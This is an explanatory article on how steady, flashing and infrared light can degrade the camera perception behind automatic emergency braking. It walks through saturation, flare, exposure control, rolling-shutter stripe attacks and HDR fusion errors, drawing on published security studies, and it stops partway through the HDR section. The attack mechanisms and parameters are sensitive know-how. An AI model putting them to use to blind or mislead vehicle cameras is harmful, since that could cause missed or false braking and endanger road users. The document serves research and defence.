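# Adversarial attacks on camera and sensor perception in automatic emergency braking

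## How automatic emergency braking detects obstacles and decides to brake

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a driver assistance system that brakes a car without driver input when its software calculates that a collision is imminent. It detects obstacles with a forward-facing camera, often combined with radar. Strong light, misleading surfaces and false radio echoes can corrupt the sensor data, and the car may then hit an obstacle or brake hard when nothing is there. Security researchers study how an attacker could deliberately cause either error.

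AEB normally comes with a forward collision warning, which gives the driver a chance to act first. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made AEB compulsory on future cars through its rule *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). In the rule, AEB covers three functions: the warning, automatic braking if the driver does not respond, and a support function that adds force if the driver presses the brake pedal too weakly. Engineers often use the term for the automatic braking alone.

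AEB is now close to standard on new American cars. In 2016, twenty manufacturers that supply nearly the whole US market pledged to put it on at least 95% of their new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. By December 2026 all of them had met the last target, which covers vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4,500 kg), according to *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. The pledge doesn't cover cars already on the road, and its requirements are modest. A system qualifies if it cuts the car's speed by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. Many current systems do much better, but a stricter federal standard will not bind manufacturers before 2029, and IIHS still advises buyers to check that the car they want has AEB.

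### From the sensors to the brakes

As a car approaches a van that has stopped in its lane, the car's camera records the scene many times a second, and its radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes. The motoring journalist Mihalascu explains in *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?* that the camera helps to tell a vehicle from a pedestrian or a cyclist, while the radar measures how far away an object is and how fast it is getting nearer. In a car without radar, the software has to calculate distance and speed from the camera images.

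Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, describe in full a camera-only system they built for a driving simulation contest. An object detector, which is a neural network, draws a box around every vehicle or person it finds in each image. It gives each box a detection confidence between 0 and 1, and the software ignores any box that scores 0.5 or less. The software then takes the middle of the box's lower edge, where the obstacle should meet the road, and converts that position in the image into a distance by assuming that the road is flat. It considers only obstacles within 1.3 metres to either side of the car's planned path, and it calculates the closing speed from the change in distance over the past second. All these steps depend on the box, so if its lower edge is slightly too high in the image, the software overestimates the distance to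 the obstacle.

Estimating closing speed takes several detections of the same van, so an object tracker links the boxes from one image to the next. Many trackers can bridge a short gap in detections, but the contest system discards its history when a detection fails. It processes ten images a second and needs at least six measurements to estimate a speed, so one lost image can delay the estimate by about half a second. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports a similar delay with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

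With a distance and a closing speed, the software can calculate the time to collision:

time to collision = distance to the obstacle ÷ closing speed

If the van is 30 metres ahead and the gap shrinks by 15 metres every second (54 km/h), the time to collision is 2 seconds, assuming neither vehicle changes speed or direction.

It also leaves out how hard the car would have to brake. Hiratsuka and colleagues therefore base the braking decision on a second quantity, the required deceleration. They subtract a 2.5-metre safety gap and the distance the car covers in a 0.4-second delay from the distance *d*, which leaves a usable distance *g*. The steady deceleration that removes a closing speed *c* within that distance is *c*² ÷ 2*g*, and the system brakes when the result exceeds 3 m/s² or when no usable distance remains. For the van, *g* is 21.5 metres and the required deceleration is 5.2 m/s²,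 so the car brakes. For an obstacle 10 metres ahead with a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time to collision is again 2 seconds, but the required deceleration is only 2.3 m/s², so the system just stops the car from speeding up. An error in the estimated speed affects this formula more than the simple one because this formula squares the speed.

Engineers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto argue that hand-written rules like these can be brittle when sensor data are noisy or the tracker makes mistakes. In *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) replaced the rules with a neural network that now runs in hundreds of thousands of cars. The network uses the recent positions, speeds and accelerations of the car and the objects around it to compute a risk score between 0 and 1, and the car brakes when the score passes a set threshold. Because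 the network receives tracked objects and no images, it cannot react to a van that the detector or tracker has lost.

Most cars respond in stages. The car may first show a dashboard light, sound an alert or lightly apply the brakes in preparation, and it brakes fully on its own only if the driver does nothing and the danger becomes critical. In many cars the driver can override the braking with the steering wheel or the accelerator, Mihalascu notes. The software keeps recalculating the risk as the car slows down and eases off the brakes once the risk seems to have passed, so braking can end early if the obstacle drops out of the sensor data.

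Designs that combine a camera and radar are common. In *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked up the AEB hardware of ten car models and found that seven definitely used both sensors, while the published descriptions of the other three were ambiguous. They also name Tesla and Subaru as makers whose cruise control relies on cameras alone. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) see the industry moving further toward camera-only designs, which would leave more cars without an independent measurement of distance.

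How much the radar helps depends on how the software combines its data with the camera's, a step called sensor fusion. Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026), in *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, built a system on a golf cart that uses radar to find objects and the camera to check them. The radar must detect an object in three consecutive updates, which filters out most false echoes. The software then counts edges, or sharp changes in brightness, in the matching patch of the camera image. If at least 2.5% of the pixels are edges, it treats the object as confirmed. The cart brakes when the object is confirmed, is between 3 and 25 metres away and has a time to collision below 3.5 seconds. The camera check guards against false radar echoes, but the cart will not brake if either sensor fails to detect the object. Other systems blend the two sensors' distance estimates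 into one. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, blending reduced the distance error caused by manipulated camera images, but the car still crashed.

### Missed braking and false braking

An AEB system can fail through missed braking, where it brakes too late or not at all for a real obstacle, or through false braking, where it brakes when there is nothing to avoid. False braking can startle the driver and increase the risk of a collision from behind. A perception error need not cause either failure. In *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that a detector may miss an object that is still too far away to matter, or the tracker may compensate for the missed detection. Only a quarter of the studies they reviewed tested the effect on the vehicle's driving.

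Engineers cannot reduce both missed obstacles and false braking by adjusting the trigger threshold alone. Real obstacles tend to score higher than harmless scenes, but the scores overlap. For example, a pedestrian in poor light may score lower than a parked car on a bend. Lowering the threshold detects more of the low-scoring real obstacles but also causes braking in more harmless scenes. Figures for two of the systems above illustrate this tradeoff.

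| System | Trigger threshold | Real obstacles missed | Responses with nothing to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf cart, camera check | 8% edge pixels | 29 of 159 | 24 of 158 |
| Golf cart, camera check | 2.5% edge pixels | 1 of 159 | 80 of 158 |
| Camera-only, replayed simulation | 4 m/s² required deceleration | 12 of 41 | 17 of 62 |
| Camera-only, replayed simulation | 2 m/s² required deceleration | 10 of 41 | 23 of 62 |

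The golf cart figures count errors in the camera check and do not measure braking. In the replayed simulation, a miss means the system did not brake at least one second before impact.

With the lower threshold that Akula and colleagues chose, the cart braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three staged runs where the object stood outside its path. False confirmations were more common in the evening, when only 27% of the camera's confirmations were correct, because street lamps and reflective surfaces also produced edges.

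With the most sensitive settings Hiratsuka and colleagues tried, which combined a wider corridor with a low trigger, the system braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 collisions. It also braked in 29 of 46 runs without any incident, mostly for cars parked along the kerb, whose bounding boxes extended sideways into the car's path. The final settings reduced false braking by narrowing the corridor and trimming the boxes. However, 12 collisions remained in one test set, and half of them involved obstacles about two metres to the side that entered the corridor late or never.

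*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a last-resort brake that backs up an automated vehicle's main driving system and is tuned to avoid false alarms. When other road users crossed the vehicle's path, it braked needlessly in 1.12% of the harmless trials and missed 24.2% of the collisions it could have avoided. Harmless encounters vastly outnumber real emergencies on the road, so even that low false alarm rate would cause many needless emergency stops. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep the braking threshold high.

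Moving the threshold trades missed obstacles against false activations, but a better score can reduce both. Wang and colleagues' network scored 67.8 out of 100 for avoiding or softening the crash in simulated accidents, against 47.5 for the carmaker's own rules, and did slightly better on harmless but misleading scenes (97.7 against 96.2). Over the first 10 million kilometres, when the network only logged its decisions, reviewers counted more than 100 justified activations for each false one. These results are for ordinary driving and do not measure how the score holds up against deliberate distortion, which can push a real obstacle below the threshold or lift a harmless scene above it. When the threshold is high, a smaller distortion can be enough to make the system miss a real obstacle, since a dim or partly hidden pedestrian may clear the threshold only narrowly even without interference.

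### What counts as a physical attack

A physical attack is deliberate interference through the scene or the sensor, without access to the vehicle's software. Someone might put a pattern on a surface that the camera will see, or shine light straight into the lens. Shen and colleagues count both as physical, unlike attacks that need internal access to the car's computers or to where its software is developed. Only 11% of the attacks in their survey needed such access. Some authors use a narrower definition. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the attacker fixes a printed pattern to a vehicle without interfering with the sensor, and the car behind brakes because its software wrongly detects that vehicle cutting in.

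Software intrusion can also cause the same crash. Zhou and colleagues used a malicious software update to alter camera images inside the car. Such an intruder can adjust each image as the car moves, and one bad update could reach a whole fleet. Light from the roadside affects only the cars that pass it, and it has to get through the lens first. Success rates from software intrusion are therefore weak evidence of what a lamp could do.

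An attack differs from an accidental disturbance only in intent. Feldman and colleagues describe a police car parked in the road with its emergency lights flashing, and an attacker who switches on the same kind of lights to disrupt passing cars. The camera receives the same light in both cases, so findings about accidents are good evidence of the physical effect, but not of how reliably an attacker could cause it at a chosen moment.

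Much of the wider research on fooling neural networks alters image files rather than physical scenes. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) separates these digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical ones, which use real objects and signals such as road signs and flashlights. A digital attack can set every pixel to an exact value, which nobody can do by altering a real street. *Safety2Drive* (2025) explains that a pattern meant for the real world has to allow for changes introduced when it is made into an object, including colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and that designers usually optimise it over many simulated views so that it works at different distances and angles. A successful digital attack shows that a detector has a weakness, but not that anyone can exploit it from outside the car.

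Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the complete design of the targeted software, a gray-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker knows none of its internals. Two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assumed white-box knowledge and 9% assumed black-box. Assuming white-box knowledge is generous to the attacker but not absurd, since some driver assistance software is public, and Zhou and colleagues note that an attacker could buy or rent the same model of car and take its system apart. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) also distinguishes knowledge of one neural network from knowledge of the whole vehicle. For example, the attacker in *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* knows the perception network or trains against a substitute, but knows nothing about the tracking and planning that come after it.

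Attacks with light tend to require less access to the vehicle's systems. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., 2026) assumes an attacker who controls only an outside lamp and has no access to the camera, its settings or the software that interprets the image. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the camera and enough light at the lens, so distance, angle and daylight limit the effect.

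## How steady bright light overloads a camera

Light passes through a series of optical and electronic stages before the object detector receives an image, and a bright source can spoil the image at several of them. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, in *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, group these stages into four layers. The first is the physical world, which includes everything in view that emits or reflects light. In the sensor layer, a lens focuses this light onto a chip covered with light-sensitive pixels. Because pixels cannot distinguish colours, a mosaic of tiny colour filters covers them. The chip converts the charge in each pixel into a number. The data preparation layer then works out the missing colours, reduces noise, adjusts brightness and usually stores each value with fewer bits than the chip delivered. The application layer contains the object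 detector and often the exposure control, which sends settings back to the chip for the next image.

Software near the end of this chain can brighten a dark area or increase weak contrast, but it cannot recover detail the chip never recorded.

### How a pixel fills with charge

When silicon absorbs a particle of light, a photon, it can release an electron. A pixel collects these electrons for as long as the exposure lasts. In *Laser Safety Calculations for Imaging Sensors*, Ritt (2019) gives the number collected as:

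electrons = quantum efficiency × light intensity × pixel area × exposure time ÷ energy of one photon

A pixel can hold only a limited number of electrons, called its full-well capacity. Quantum efficiency is the share of arriving photons that produce an electron. If the capacity is 10,000 electrons and the quantum efficiency is 50%, then 20,000 photons fill the pixel. The pixel is then saturated, and more light doesn't change its value. A headlamp and the sunlit white paint beside it may therefore appear as the same white even if their brightness differs a thousandfold.

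Ritt points out that exposure control usually keeps the average pixel at about half its maximum value, so a lamp only has to supply the rest to saturate it. In the example, that takes another 10,000 photons. Halving the exposure time doubles the light level a pixel can take before it saturates, but it also halves the charge from everything else in view.

LED traffic lights flicker too fast for people to notice, but a very short exposure can fall between two flashes and make a lit signal look dark. *A 3.0 µm Pixels and 1.5 µm Pixels Combined Complementary Metal-Oxide Semiconductor* (2023) explains that an exposure long enough to catch the flicker, however, tends to saturate the pixel.

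### Dynamic range

At the other end of the scale, the electronics add a random error of a few electrons to every reading, and a signal weaker than this noise floor is lost. The ratio between the brightest and the darkest signal that a sensor can record at once is its dynamic range, which engineers express in decibels (dB):

dynamic range = 20 × log₁₀(full-well capacity ÷ noise floor)

A pixel with a capacity of 10,000 electrons and a noise floor of 3 has a dynamic range of about 3,300 to 1, or about 70 dB, where every 20 dB is a factor of ten. According to *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well*, the scene in front of a car can exceed 130 dB, or about 3 million to 1, which is roughly a thousand times the range of this pixel. Near the end of a tunnel, a camera built from such pixels can show the sunlit road outside or a dark van still inside, but not both.

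Automotive cameras therefore use several methods to widen the range. Many rely on HDR fusion, which merges exposures of different lengths into one image. It needs no change to the pixels, but the exposures happen at different moments, which makes it vulnerable to flashing light in a way that it isn't to steady light. *Automotive 2.1 μm Full-Depth Deep Trench Isolation CMOS Image Sensor* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Samsung pixel design that avoids this time gap. Each pixel contains a large light-sensitive area and a small one that is ten times less sensitive, and charge that overflows from the small area goes into a store that holds 210,000 electrons. The top of the range is then equivalent to 2.1 million electrons in the large area. With the chip's read noise of 0.83 electrons, this would give a range of 128 dB, but heat adds noise and reduces the range to 120 dB, or a million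 to one, at 85 °C. In a sample image taken inside a tunnel, objects on both sides of the exit are clearly recognisable.

The headline figure does not reflect performance at every brightness level. Where the chip switches from one reading to the next, the signal can drop to about 18 times the noise when the chip is hot. That is still usable, but faint contrasts become harder to detect. A better chip also cannot remove light that the lens has scattered across the image.

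### What bright light does to an obstacle beside it

Writers on camera security often use "blinding" for four effects: local saturation, flare, a change in automatic exposure, and lasting damage. These effects differ in how much of the scene they hide and in how long the image takes to recover.

Local saturation hides whatever lies behind or very close to the light in the image. A distant lamp would cover only a few pixels through a perfect lens, but real lenses scatter some light sideways, which enlarges the white spot. Ritt calculated the spot's size for lasers and compared the results with camera images. Diffraction, the slight spreading of light at the lens opening, explained the small spots, while scattered light dominated the large ones. In Ritt's scattering equation, ten times as much light makes a large spot only about 2.5 times as wide, so whiting out the whole image takes far more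 light than saturating a few pixels. The amount of scatter also varied widely among the lenses Ritt measured, so the same lamp can affect two cameras quite differently.

The white spot hides only pedestrians who fall inside it. The camera recovers quickly because the chip empties its pixels before each new exposure. The Samsung chip can take up to 36 images a second, and at that rate the next exposure is less than 30 milliseconds away.

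Flare, which is stray light inside the lens, reaches further across the image and appears as a pale veil or as streaks, rings and bright patches. Manufacturing flaws and the microscopic scratches a lens picks up in everyday use can cause it, as Feldman and colleagues note. The veil adds roughly the same amount of light to an obstacle and to the road behind it, which shrinks the relative difference between them. Suppose a pedestrian produces 1,000 electrons per pixel and the background 2,000. If flare adds 6,000 to both, the values become 7,000 and 8,000, so the background goes from twice as bright as the pedestrian to only 14% brighter.

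Flare, unlike saturation, can leave part of the scene's original contrast in the image data. *FlareX* (2025) shows images in which a detector missed bicycles and motorcycles behind flare but found them after software removed the flare. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often removal works. Flare disappears as soon as the bright light stops hitting the lens.

A lamp doesn't always make a nearby obstacle harder to see. When Domeke and colleagues placed a pulsed light near a pedestrian, the image area around the person brightened by a median of 305%, and its measured contrast with the background rose. Glare and a dark band still hid parts of the road nearby.

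Automatic exposure can hide obstacles that the stray light does not reach. When a bright source enters the view, the camera shortens the exposure or lowers the gain, the amplification of the signal. This limits the saturation but darkens the rest of the scene. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothes at night might produce a signal of 40 electrons per pixel. If the camera cuts the exposure to an eighth, 5 electrons remain, barely more than the noise floor of 3, and the pedestrian may disappear from the image. Oncoming headlights can have this effect without anyone intending it.

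Exposure control also needs time. It measures the brightness of one image, corrects the settings for a later one and repeats this until the result is stable. Faster correction would make the picture flicker with every passing reflection. Because of this delay, the image stays too dark after the light has gone, typically for a fraction of a second. A car at 54 km/h travels 4.5 metres in 0.3 seconds.

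Heat causes the lasting damage. A lens can concentrate a laser beam by a factor of a million or more, according to *Visible-Band Nanosecond Pulsed Laser Damage Thresholds of Silicon 2D Imaging Arrays*, and the hot spot can break electrical connections in the chip or fuse them together. The affected pixels never recover, although an obstacle elsewhere in the image may still be clearly visible.

Damaging a camera takes far more light than saturating it. Ritt's figures for one camera imply that, with an exposure of 10 milliseconds, a pixel starts to saturate at about a hundred-billionth of the intensity that would damage it. Disabling a whole image takes much more light than starting to saturate one pixel, but *Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* (2024) still puts the power needed to dazzle a sensor several orders of magnitude below the power needed to damage it. An attacker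 can therefore hide an obstacle with far too little light to damage the camera, so finding the camera undamaged does not rule out an attack.

### The early camera experiments

Two laboratory studies from the mid-2010s shaped much of the later discussion. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) tested the Mobileye C2-270, a camera that drivers could fit behind the windscreen to warn them about vehicles, pedestrians and lane departures, but which could not brake the car. The researchers shone LEDs and a laser at the camera indoors from 50 to 200 centimetres away, both in the dark and with the room lit to 250 lux, and recorded images of 320 by 240 pixels.

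They measured the effect by counting how many pixels had each shade of grey and comparing the counts with the light off and on. A correlation of 1 means the two distributions had the same shape, and a value near 0 means that they had little in common. For a white LED lamp at full power, the results were:

| Distance to the camera | Correlation, dark room | Correlation, lit room |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.11 | 0.40 |
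| 100 cm | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 150 cm | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| 200 cm | 0.32 | 0.93 |

In the room lit to 250 lux, which is dim compared with daylight, the effect had almost disappeared at 1.5 metres. The measure is also crude because it ignores where the bright pixels are in the image. A low value shows that the picture changed a great deal, but it doesn't prove that a detector would have missed a particular car.

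Distance severely limits any lamp that spreads its light. Under the inverse-square law, twice the distance takes four times the light, so matching an effect from 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres would take 625 times as much. Petit and colleagues cite this law but wrote that the number of lamps needed grows exponentially with distance, which is faster than the law implies. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) repeats the exponential claim for the power of the source.

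A laser beam spreads much less, and the laser strongly overexposed the image, with a correlation of 0.15. But the beam was only about 1.5 millimetres wide at half a metre and the camera lens about 5 millimetres, and the researchers described hitting such a target on a moving car as challenging. They expected similar results outdoors but had not tested this.

In a second experiment, they switched each light on suddenly and timed how long the image stayed disturbed. The white LED disturbed the image for 0.4 to 1.7 seconds. An infrared LED array blinded the camera for 5.3 seconds, which includes the roughly five seconds the array was on. The camera recovered 0.3 seconds after the array went off. The camera did not adapt to the laser.

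Only one of their demonstrations tested the warning system. The researchers played dashcam footage on a tablet in front of the camera while a simulator reported a speed of 130 km/h. The system normally detected the vehicle ahead, but with the laser on, its display went blank. This shows that an overloaded image could suppress a detection in a commercial product. The demonstration took place indoors with a stationary camera and did not include a braking system.

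A year later, Yan, Xu and Liu, in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), ran a similar test with a calibration board one metre in front of a camera. They describe a bench test in which they watched the camera's image output; they used a Tesla Model S for their radar and ultrasonic experiments. LED light aimed at the board washed out the board's centre, and LED light aimed at the lens whited out the whole image. A laser had almost no effect when aimed at the board, but blinded the camera completely for about three seconds when aimed at the lens. An unsteady beam, meant to imitate a hand-held or accidental exposure, also spoiled the image, though less strongly.

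Yan and colleagues also recorded lasting damage. After a few seconds of laser light from within half a metre, a dark curve remained in the image, and only a new sensor chip could remove it. They thought that blinding the camera might make a car swerve or brake suddenly, but they did not test either outcome.

Later researchers were more sceptical about range. Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, stressed that Petit and colleagues had used low-quality images and worked only at distances of 50 to 200 centimetres. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* called LED blinding impractical because it works only within a few metres and in the dark. It also suggested that attackers may not need to blind the camera completely if they can mislead the software that interprets the image.

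Cameras have changed too. In a test by Kühr and colleagues, a detector missed a stop sign ten metres away when strong light overloaded an ordinary image, but found it with high dynamic range imaging. A laser's success against a 2015 camera is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a current one, although enough light can still exceed any camera's dynamic range.

*Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) went beyond single images by repeating the laser test on a small self-driving model car with a depth camera, aiming to degrade its obstacle detection and braking while it drove. Feldman and colleagues found that earlier work on flare had mostly judged the quality of still images and had rarely tested how well detectors performed on them.

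### Why infrared light affects some cameras

The two early studies got different results with infrared light. It nearly blinded the Mobileye camera at close range in the dark, but Yan and colleagues saw no effect on their camera and suspected that its filters had blocked the light.

People see wavelengths up to roughly 700 to 760 nanometres, but the typical silicon chips in vehicle cameras also respond to near-infrared light between 780 and 1,000 nanometres, as *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) explains. This light fills a pixel just as visible light does, so many colour cameras have an infrared-cut filter. The filter sits in front of the colour mosaic, according to *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). An infrared lamp can saturate a camera that has no filter or a leaky one, while a camera with a good filter barely registers it.

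Some designers let infrared in because it improves a camera's images at night. Some cameras have infrared pixels alongside the red, green and blue ones, and some security cameras move their infrared-blocking filter aside after dark. So whether an infrared lamp can disturb a car depends on the camera, and possibly on the time of day.

In *I Can See the Light*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021) found that the cameras of a Tesla Model 3 picked up infrared light, which appears magenta in the image, and that the car mistook an infrared source for a red traffic light. The driver is unlikely to notice such a light. Of 200 people tested, seven could see light beyond 780 nanometres and none could see it beyond 900.

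Daylight also weakens infrared interference. In the lit room, the array that had nearly blinded the Mobileye camera left the correlation at 0.83 or higher, even at full power.

### Low sun

The sun overloads cameras in the same way, without an attacker. When it is low over the road ahead, its image saturates, flare spreads from it across the scene, and exposure control darkens the rest of the image. A van between the car and the sun is especially hard to record because the side facing the camera is in shadow, which puts one of the darkest objects in view right beside the brightest.

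The sun is worse than a lamp in some ways. It is so far away that its light doesn't weaken as the car moves, and it can stay in view for kilometres and affect every car heading the same way. But it is milder on an open road, where the exposure control has time to settle. The light changes suddenly when the car leaves a tunnel or the sun appears from behind a building.

NHTSA is investigating about 3.2 million Teslas, according to an Electrek report relayed in July 2026 by the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技 in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). The investigation covers nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal, in which the company's "Full Self-Driving" driver assistance was in use. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras. The report doesn't say how many crashes involved the sun, and the investigation concerns driver assistance in general, not AEB. Still, the investigation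 suggests that overloaded cameras are a practical safety concern even without deliberate interference.

Glare is also difficult to simulate because its shape and strength depend on the design of the lens and its coatings. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) examined a truck that reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. The study concluded that simulation could not give reliable results for low sun and set up a test with a scale-model truck and a real camera.

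## How flashing light exploits the way cameras build an image

A flashing lamp can spoil an image more than a steady lamp of the same average brightness, because a camera does not record the whole image at once. Most camera chips expose the image row by row, and many cameras also merge several exposures taken one after another. These pieces combine properly only if the light stays the same throughout. Steady light, such as low sun, adds to every row and every exposure in proportion to exposure time, so the camera handles it like any other bright scene. A light that changes during capture reaches some rows or exposures and misses others, so the image can contain stripes or brightness errors that were not in the scene.

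### Stripes from a rolling shutter

A chip with a rolling shutter has nowhere to store the charge of a whole image, so it exposes and reads one row after another, usually from top to bottom. A global shutter exposes all rows at once, but it needs extra memory on the chip and costs more. In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked with the main camera from a reference design for self-driving cars by the Chinese company Baidu. Its image has 1,088 rows, and each row starts 30 microseconds after the one above it, so the last row starts about 33 milliseconds after the first. A flash much shorter than 33 milliseconds brightens only the rows collecting light at that moment, which leaves a horizontal stripe.

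The exposure time limits how narrow a stripe can be, because neighbouring rows collect light at overlapping times:

rows brightened by a very short flash ≈ exposure time ÷ delay between rows

With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the Baidu camera collects light on about 33 rows at once, so even the shortest flash produces a stripe about 33 rows high. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, the stripe covers about 333 rows, nearly a third of the image. Fine stripes need short exposures, which cameras use in good light. At night, exposures are longer and the stripes blur together.

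Ordinary lamps can cause stripes too, because many dimmable LEDs work by switching on and off very quickly. *RIFLE* (2025) describes how LED and OLED screens leave the same kind of stripes in smartphone pictures. Many automotive chips already have functions to reduce LED flicker, but Kühr and colleagues note that manufacturers often keep the methods secret.

Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, studied how stripes affect object detectors. Their pulsed laser produced stripes in all seven rolling-shutter cameras they tried, which included a webcam, a phone and several security cameras but no car camera. It produced none in an eighth camera, which had a global shutter. The researchers then recorded stripe patterns in a dark room and overlaid them on frames from 50 driving videos and 25 surveillance videos. They counted an object as hidden if the detector no longer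 drew a box that closely matched the original one.

To separate the effect of the light's pattern from that of its amount, Köhler and colleagues kept the total time the laser was on during each image the same, but divided it into more and narrower stripes. The detectors lost more objects as the stripes got narrower. With the narrowest stripes and the exposure time the camera chose on a cloudy day, Faster R-CNN lost 51% of the objects and SSD, a faster but less accurate detector, lost 82%. Köhler and colleagues explain that detectors depend heavily on fine detail such as edges, which narrow stripes disturb across much of the image. A steady beam saturates one area and leaves much of the rest usable.

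Stripes are also harder to detect automatically. The researchers measured how much each image differed from the one before and set an alarm threshold that normal driving never exceeded. This check detected every simulated blinding attack, but only 6.55% of the stripe attacks.

Köhler and colleagues also ran a closed-loop test in a driving simulator, with 50 runs for each scenario and condition. The simulated car used Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, and relied on one camera to detect obstacles. The car hit a pedestrian crossing the road in 5% of normal runs. Stripes in the image raised this to 67% with SSD and 47% with Faster R-CNN. Collisions with a cyclist rose from 15% to 65% with SSD and from none to 97% with Faster R-CNN. The car braked noticeably later in both scenarios.

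This is direct evidence that stripes can cause missed braking, although in a complete self-driving system rather than in AEB. The researchers added the stripes to the images with software, so the test does not show whether someone at the roadside could keep a laser on a moving car's camera. Pylot also had no second sensor to confirm an obstacle, since it used its lidar only to locate the car itself.

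### GhostStripe and traffic signs

An attacker can also create stripes without pointing a light at the camera. In *Invisible Perturbations* (2021), Sayles, Hooda and colleagues modulated the light falling on an object. People saw a normally lit object, but the camera recorded stripes that caused an image classifier to mislabel it. In up to 84% of attempts, the classifier gave the specific wrong label the researchers had chosen.

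Guo and colleagues applied this idea to traffic signs with GhostStripe, a system that shines flickering coloured LEDs on a sign. They wanted the car to misread the sign the same way in consecutive images, because a reading that keeps changing could reveal a fault and trigger a safe stop. This is difficult because the stripes drift up or down the image unless the flicker matches the camera's frame rate, and because the sign moves and grows in the image as the car approaches. GhostStripe therefore tracked the car and kept adjusting the light. A second version also let the attacker choose which wrong sign the car would read, but it needed a sensor clipped to the power wire of the car's camera, so the attacker would first need physical access to the car.

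The researchers drove past a stop sign at about 10 km/h in daytime. Randomly placed stripes almost never changed how the classifier read the sign. Stripes without timing control changed the reading in 54.5% of images on average, but the wrong answer varied from one image to the next. When the attacker knew the classifier's design, the version that left the car untouched caused a misreading in 81.5% of images on average, and the version with the clipped-on sensor made the classifier report the attacker's chosen sign in 83.2%. In the best runs, the same wrong reading appeared in more than 94% of images for the first version and more than 97% for the second. Further runs at up to 30 km/h showed no clear effect of speed.

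Long exposures defeated GhostStripe, as expected from the overlap between rows. In tests on a scale model of a road, the targeted attack failed at every distance when the exposure was 1/250 of a second, long enough for about 133 rows to overlap. Strong ambient light also weakened the attack by overpowering the LEDs. Guo and colleagues argue that the exposure limit matters little in practice because vehicle cameras need exposures below 1/500 of a second to avoid motion blur, though this is more plausible by day than at night.

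GhostStripe provides little evidence about braking for obstacles. The stripes changed how the classifier labeled the sign, but they had a negligible effect on the detector that located it, and AEB depends on locating a vehicle or person. The study also did not test driving decisions. A sign is an easier target than a pedestrian because it stays in one place and the attacker can prepare the light pattern in advance.

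Later work has mostly targeted signs and signals. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the project with a software defence and tests against the sign detector. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) reviews another rolling-shutter attack, in which a laser aimed at the camera makes a car detect a green traffic light as red or, less reliably, a red one as green. The attacker has to synchronise the laser with the camera and keep the beam on the moving car.

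### Conflicting exposures in HDR fusion

HDR fusion has a different weakness. The short exposure captures the bright parts of the scene and the longer ones capture the dark parts. Before merging them, the software has to correct for their different lengths. A simple method is to divide the charge in each pixel by the exposure time, which gives the brightness of that part of the scene. If the light has stayed the same, all exposures should give about the same brightness.

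Suppose a pedestrian's coat produces 20 electrons per millisecond in a pixel, and the camera takes a 1-millisecond exposure and a 10-millisecond exposure. The table compares a flash and a steady lamp that each add 600 electrons to the long exposure.

| Light on the pixel | Short exposure (1 ms) | Long exposure (10 ms) | Brightness estimates (electrons per ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra light | 20 electrons | 200 electrons | 20 and 20 |
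| Steady lamp | 80 electrons | 800 electrons | 80 and 80 |
| Flash during the long exposure only | 20 electrons | 800 electrons | 20 and 80 |

The steady lamp makes the pixel brighter, but the two exposures still agree. After the flash, the short exposure puts the coat at 20 and the long one puts it at 80, although both recorded the same coat. If the software gives both exposures equal weight, it arrives at 50, which is wrong with or without the lamp. Domeke and colleagues derive the general rule:

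fused brightness = true brightness + *w* × extra brightness

Here *w* is the affected exposure's share of the total weight. In the example, this gives 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50. The software usually sets the weights separately for each pixel, so the size of the error can vary across the image.

Domeke and colleagues suggest two ways that extra light could make an image darker. One involves tone mapping, the step after fusion in which the camera compresses the wide brightness range into the narrower range of a normal image. If the flash has raised the fused values, tone mapping may darken the whole picture as if the scene itself were bright.

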